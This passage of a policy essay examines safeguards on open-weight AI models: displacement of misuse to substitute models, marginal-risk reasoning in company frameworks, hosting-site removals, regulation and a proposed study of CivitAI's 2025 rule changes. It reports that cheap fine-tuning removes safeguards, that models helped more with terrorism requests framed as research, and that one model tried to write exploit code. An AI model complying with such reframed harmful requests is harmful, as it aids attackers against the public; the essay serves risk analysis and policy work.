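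Companies already reason similarly about their safeguards, mostly on closed models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred, directly or indirectly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Google DeepMind writes in its policy that the social value of some protective measures is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied".

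OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

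Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can relax safeguards without adding to misuse. For risk to stay the same, misusers would have to know about the unguarded model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. In the formula, dr would have to equal 1. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A company may also misjudge its rival, because it can't see all of the rival's safeguards and may rely on the rival's own claims about what its model can do.

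Developers can judge the added risk of each release accurately and still allow a large total increase. If each new model adds 3% to the risk posed by those before it, 20 releases raise the total by 1.03^20 − 1 ≈ 81%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with the riskiest existing ones or with a world without modern AI. Only the second comparison would show the whole increase. *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong essay, adds that a developer can make any increase look acceptable by dividing it into smaller steps. Its author concedes that the risks from different developers overlap, so they can't simply be added together.

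A company can be legally liable for harm even if its own precautions would not have prevented it. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. No single mine owner could have prevented the cancer by protecting the worker, but courts in some places would hold all five liable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats this as a collective action problem, in which each party's reasonable choice leads to a bad result for everyone. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic would also have to explain publicly how it compared itself with competitors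 and what it had done to encourage regulation.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think it is better for a company to admit such limits than to make promises it won't keep. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open about their risks.

A company acting alone can still reduce harm by hardening its model. The benefit is greatest for the most capable open-weight model, because the people it blocks have no equally good alternative. For a model with many equals, the benefit comes mainly from people who give up rather than switch. The leading model's larger benefit may not last, since another company may release a similar model with little testing.

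### False reassurance

A safeguard can also increase harm by leading a developer to release a model it would otherwise have kept private. Suppose a model would add 100 units of harm if released without a safeguard, so its developer keeps the weights private. Tests then suggest that a new safeguard would prevent 95 of those units, and the developer accepts the remaining 5 and publishes the weights. If the safeguard actually prevents only 30, it reduces the harm from the published model but has led to a release that adds 70 units.

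The false claim on the original OxyContin label helped Purdue sell the drug for a wide range of conditions. The later crush-resistant version could have caused a similar misunderstanding. It received an official "abuse-deterrent" designation in 2013, but as Alpert and colleagues note, crush resistance can't stop people from swallowing more pills than their doctor prescribed. A doctor who took the designation to mean the drug was less addictive might have prescribed it more freely. This probably did not happen on a large scale, since OxyContin prescriptions fell in the years after the reformulation.

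AI developers could easily make this mistake, because the inventors of several safeguards have overestimated how long those safeguards last. Tse and colleagues advise developers to treat risk estimates for open-weight models as more uncertain than those for closed ones, and to account for that uncertainty when deciding on release.

A safer approach is to base the decision to publish a model on tests with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the risk is acceptable even then, the decision doesn't depend on the safeguard, which adds a margin of safety. This works only if the testers are as good as real attackers at bringing out the model's dangerous abilities.

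False reassurance matters less when the developer would have released the model anyway, perhaps because its business depends on open weights. In that case even a weak safeguard is an improvement, as long as it doesn't hinder honest users too much.

### Common abuse and rare catastrophes

Fraud, harassment and fake sexual images involve many misusers who each do limited damage. A 36% reduction would spare many victims, even if thousands of misusers got past the safeguard. Catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack that spreads widely, might involve only a handful of people, and a single success could outweigh all the harm the safeguard prevented elsewhere. The formula still applies to the expected number of successful attacks, but its terms may have very different values.

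r may be much lower for long and difficult technical projects than for fraud, because a weaker model may be good enough for fraud but fail at such a project. Suppose five people a year attempt a catastrophic attack, each with a 1% chance of success using the best open-weight model and a 0.1% chance using a substitute, so r is 0.1. If a safeguard blocks half of them and all of those blocked switch to the substitute, the expected number of successes still falls by 45%, from 0.05 to 0.0275 a year. This benefit disappears once an unguarded model reaches the same ability.

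The share of attackers blocked may be lower too, because even someone working alone may be able to pay for an attack on the safeguard. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. That limit is far above the $50 to $200 of computing that would probably undo the most durable safeguard tested so far. Novices would more likely struggle with the technical work than with the cost.

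The likely attackers also differ by field. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from cyberattacks to come from advanced groups that use AI to expand their operations. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers two groups separately: people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and well-funded teams that want to develop new ones. A safeguard that takes weeks of skilled work to break might stop a beginner working alone, but a well-funded team could easily afford that work.

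*Who Does Withholding Delay?* tries to account for both common and catastrophic harm. In its model, harm can grow faster than the attackers' advantage over defenders, and irreversible releases carry an added penalty. The paper compares four policies, ranging from controlled access to open weights with few restrictions. Each policy is best under some assumptions, and how often each is best depends strongly on the range of input values considered.

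Better evidence on those inputs would therefore be more useful than a more elaborate formula. A developer worried about catastrophe most needs to know how soon an unguarded model could do the same job, while one trying to reduce fraud or harassment most needs to know how many people give up when a model refuses.

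## How could displacement be limited and measured?

Displacement would be smaller if developers, hosting sites and governments acted on a model's close substitutes as well as on the model itself, or protected the likely targets of misuse directly. They have tried some of these measures, but none covers every substitute. Researchers could measure displacement by comparing online communities that relied heavily on a model or site with communities that hardly used it, before and after it was blocked. CivitAI's rule changes in spring 2025 are probably the best past case to study.

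### Common safeguards for the leading open models

If every developer of a leading open-weight model used equally strong safeguards, someone blocked from misusing one model could not simply switch to another. A shared standard would also protect careful developers from losing users to careless ones, which seems to be a real danger. After users complained about the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI appears to have gone back to training on sexual images for SDXL, released in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues found 19,015 versions of SDXL modified for sexual content on CivitAI, compared with 186 for Stable Diffusion 2.

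Developers are far from a common standard. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten popular open-weight language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, one (for gpt-oss) described tests under tampering, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Developers may do more than they report, but Casper and colleagues think companies have little incentive to invest in safeguards that can resist only some attacks.

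An easier first step would be to make developers test how easily their safeguards can be removed. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, argues in CTC Sentinel (2026) that developers should try to remove their own models' refusals before releasing the weights, and publish the results. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, which Hadley overlooks when he says he knows of no major release with such a test. Few other developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Transformer notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

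Tse and colleagues propose stricter requirements for more capable models. An open-weight model that surpassed the best closed models would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one far behind them would need only a simplified evaluation. This would focus effort on the models where a safeguard prevents the most harm, and spare small developers most of the cost.

The main objection to a standard is that adopting it in one country leaves other countries' models available. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and urges the United States to develop safer models. These would give honest users a better choice, but a standard would need support in both the United States and China to limit displacement. The framework by Tse and colleagues is a modest start because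 a leading Chinese developer helped write it, but it is voluntary.

### What the law requires so far

The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act and the accompanying Code of Practice, which Özcan and colleagues describe as a voluntary guide to complying with the law. Under the code, developers of open models that pose systemic risk should evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. Tse and colleagues write that someone who modifies a model can become legally responsible as its provider if the changes significantly alter its capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a model's refusals might count as such a change, but the rule would be hard to enforce against more than a thousand makers of uncensored variants, many of them anonymous.

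In China, a national standards committee has advised developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, list prohibited uses and warn users about risks. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and to develop classified tests of the models' cyber abilities. Neither the Chinese advice nor the US order specifies how much tampering a safeguard must withstand. American lawmakers who wanted to go further would face a constitutional question. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, which the US constitution protects.

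### Removing harmful variants from sharing sites

Many misusers choose whatever is most convenient, so sites such as Hugging Face and CivitAI could deter some of them by removing uncensored model variants. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert who spoke to Stokel-Walker, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering the resulting model to everyone.

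Hugging Face enforces its rules unevenly. Its policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. In early October 2026, the company removed a variant advertised for cyberattacks but left up similar models from the same uploader, and did not explain why. A European watchdog's test found that seven of the site's nine top image tools would undress a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Casper and colleagues say that hosting sites struggle to find models that break their rules because there are so many to check.

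Removed models often reappear elsewhere. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found on eight sites 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for uses that such sites prohibit or restrict, counting each version and copy separately. More than a third involved copyright or similar infringement, and about 41% had copies on more than one site. CivitAI tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, and the next day many of its harmful models appeared on an archive site with no content policy.

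Wang and colleagues also report that 12% of the models remained accessible after their original sites had banned them. It isn't clear whether this means 12% of all the models (about 2,900) or of those on the archive site (about 1,000).

These figures count listings, and we don't know how many users followed the models to the archive. When thousands of models appear there overnight, the archive's operators most likely copied them in bulk. It mostly links to files stored on other sites, so some of its listings would stop working if those sites deleted the files.

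In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, CivitAI went further and banned all models of real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 files on the site before the ban and found that 33,804 imitated real people. It cites a report that about 5,000 such models moved to Hugging Face afterwards. That is roughly 15% of the 33,804, so most may never have reappeared there. But the 5,000 could include the most popular ones, and people who had already downloaded the others still have them. A year later, Wang and colleagues found only 621 harmful image models of any kind on Hugging Face. Either Hugging Face had removed many of the 5,000 or their uploaders had avoided words that a search would find.

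Objecting to a model can also draw attention to it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes an artist who complained that a model on CivitAI imitated their style. The company's staff replied that the complaint had led many more users to make similar models, and that CivitAI would hold a contest for them.

Sites could limit reappearance by sharing information, so that a model removed from one site would also be removed from the others. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of coordination. Software that identifies which model a variant came from could help find disguised copies, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models. People could still get removed models from an archive that refused to cooperate.

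### Duties on companies that run models

The largest open-weight models are too big for home computers. Most people can use Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, only through a company that runs it for them. In CTC Sentinel, Hadley proposes that such companies check large-scale users of models without refusals. A few companies can make a big difference, because Wang and colleagues found two that offered ready-to-use access to 3,930 harmful image models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model, but only at the right chokepoints.

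These checks would not cover people who run small models on their own laptops, and a hosting company could move to a country with looser rules. The checks would also intrude on honest customers, many of whom choose open models for privacy. Lawmakers have not settled who is responsible when someone alters a published model to cause harm, so requirements to run such checks are still mostly proposals.

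Some blocked customers might not need an uncensored model, because an ordinary one may help them if they claim a legitimate purpose. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism reported on nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Twenty-five of the models still had their ordinary safeguards, and four were closed. About a third of all the responses gave assistance beyond what a web search would provide. The models complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was harmful and 42% of the same requests when the stated purpose was research.

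### Staged release and withholding

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can offer the model to selected testers or through its own servers, where it can still improve the safeguards and close accounts. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Security companies it had vetted tested the model first, other users then got access through its servers, and Z.AI published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Moonshot moved faster with Kimi K3, publishing the weights on 27 July after running the model on servers for only 11 days. Four days before publication, British and American government testers reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write code that exploits software flaws.

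Staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but it can't protect a model after publication. Hugging Face had removed an uncensored variant of GLM-5.3 by early October, but others were still available in November. Casper and colleagues discuss keeping part of a model on the developer's servers so that users never have all the weights. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

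Withholding a model's weights prevents tampering unless someone steals them. But people who want to misuse AI can still turn to other open models, which keep improving. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that in July 2026 the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If other developers keep releasing open models with a similar lag, withholding one model may delay misuse by only a few months.

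Withholding model weights also affects honest users, some of whom have no good substitute. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside company. Speakers of less common languages may need to adapt a model themselves because its developer has no commercial reason to do it for them. Security teams can run open models on their own machines to look for flaws, without depending on a handful of suppliers. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best available. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that companies with closed models frequently adopt safety practices first developed for open ones.

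Hadley thinks some models may be too dangerous to publish but still calls open models among the most valuable developments in AI. The case for withholding a model is therefore strongest when it would give misusers a dangerous ability that no available substitute has. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend suspending a release when a model crosses a preset limit for a field such as biological weapons.

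### Defences that don't depend on the model

Some defences work whichever model a misuser has chosen. For example, someone who wants to make a dangerous virus may need to order DNA from a company, which can check the requested sequence before making it. The check works equally well whether the customer used an uncensored model, a closed model or a textbook. Tse and colleagues list mandatory checks among the ways to make society more resilient, and Transformer calls for more rigorous screening than companies now carry out.

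Misusers can still look for a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders, so screening can also displace misuse. But there are far fewer DNA suppliers than downloadable models, and governments can inspect the suppliers. In cybersecurity, the equivalent is to fix software flaws before attackers use them. Harms such as harassment have no similar chokepoint, because a person can make a fake image at home and send it directly to the victim.

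Laws against sharing fake sexual images come closest to limiting displacement, since they apply no matter how someone made the image. These laws may also change how people make the images. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that as penalties for sharing have grown, some users have learned to make the images privately. If those users keep the images to themselves, the law has probably reduced the harm, but researchers who study public websites would not see the move to private production.

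### A study that could detect displacement

The study needs an event that suddenly blocks one route and affects some communities much more than others. Researchers would measure how much each forum or chat group relied on the blocked model or site, for instance by counting what share of its links to image models went there. They would then compare changes in the more and less reliant groups, as economists did with states that had more or less OxyContin misuse. The table gives invented monthly figures per 1,000 members.

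| | Dependent groups, before → after | Other groups, before → after | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts using the blocked models | 40 → 10 | 10 → 4 | −24 |
| Posts using close substitutes | 10 → 36 | 40 → 50 | +16 |
| Verified reports of abuse | 5.0 → 4.6 | 5.0 → 5.2 | −0.6 |

In this example, substitutes replaced 16 / 24 ≈ 67% of the lost use, but abuse still fell by 0.6 reports relative to the other groups. Counting only the blocked models would greatly overestimate the benefit. If we looked only at the dependent groups, we would put the replacement at 26 / 30 ≈ 87%, because substitutes were becoming more popular in the other groups too.

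The researchers would have to track all the close substitutes together, because leaving out generic pills and Opana ER caused serious problems in the OxyContin studies. For fake sexual images, the substitutes include copies of the model on other sites, other open models, websites that make the images for customers, and closed generators with loose rules. They should count downloads and forum mentions for each, and match duplicate files so that they don't count an archived copy as a new model.

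Researchers should also choose the main outcome before they see the data. A good choice would be the number of people a hotline or platform confirms as victims of fake sexual images, because the aim is to reduce harm rather than to make one model less popular. Measuring it after six months and again after three years would help catch delayed effects, similar to the later rise in fentanyl deaths. They should also state in advance the smallest effect the study could detect. Otherwise, they might mistake an imprecise result for evidence that nothing changed.

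People who move between communities could distort the comparison. If members of a dependent group join a less dependent one and continue the abuse there, abuse will fall in the first group and rise in the second, making the intervention look more effective than it was. Researchers could check for this by following usernames across sites and by looking at total abuse across all groups.

### CivitAI's rule changes as a test case

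CivitAI's changes in April and May 2025 meet several of these requirements. Their dates are known, they affected a site that some communities used far more than others, and researchers had already counted many of the site's models. The changes came weeks apart, so a study would probably have to treat them as one event.

The trend before the changes is hard to establish. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that the number of deepfake models on CivitAI and Hugging Face jumped in August 2024, when the image model Flux came out. A study could start after the jump, but it would then have only about eight months of data from before the changes. In May 2025, the United States also made it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent. Comparing more dependent communities with less dependent ones would remove the law's effect only if the law affected both equally.

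*12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 websites that hosted fake videos of about 1,200 celebrities. To test for displacement, researchers could count new videos of those celebrities on the remaining sites and compare the increase with that for similarly famous people who had not appeared on the seized sites. A larger increase for the first group would suggest displacement. This comparison would show where people share and watch the videos, but it would not show which models they use to make them.

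A hosting site could produce better evidence by removing models in random order. If it had more suspect models than its staff could review at once, it could divide them into groups of close substitutes and draw lots to decide which group to review first. It could then use downloads of substitutes on other sites to measure how many users moved, without leaving harmful models up longer than its backlog already required.

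All these events involve removing models or videos, so they can't show exactly what hardening a model would do. Removal makes a model harder to find but leaves saved copies unchanged. Releasing a hardened model also leaves older versions available, as happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Studying either kind of change would still show how readily people switch tools when their usual one becomes less convenient.

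### The missing data

The most useful missing data are daily download figures for the models that sites removed. Hosting companies may still have these figures and could share totals without identifying anyone. Public pages are a poor replacement. Kamachee and colleagues looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, and could not count the models or videos on most of them.

Records of harm rarely show which model someone used. Hotlines and police could ask victims and offenders and record the answer, even if it is often "unknown". Tse and colleagues suggest that developers also look for indirect signs, such as patterns of abuse on similar closed services. If a type of request became more common on closed services just after a sharing site removed the models that specialised in it, some users probably switched to those services.

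Private use would still be hard to see. Researchers could learn about it by confidentially surveying the same people several times, as in the Australian study of people who tampered with prescription opioids. But people who make illegal images may be much less willing to take part.
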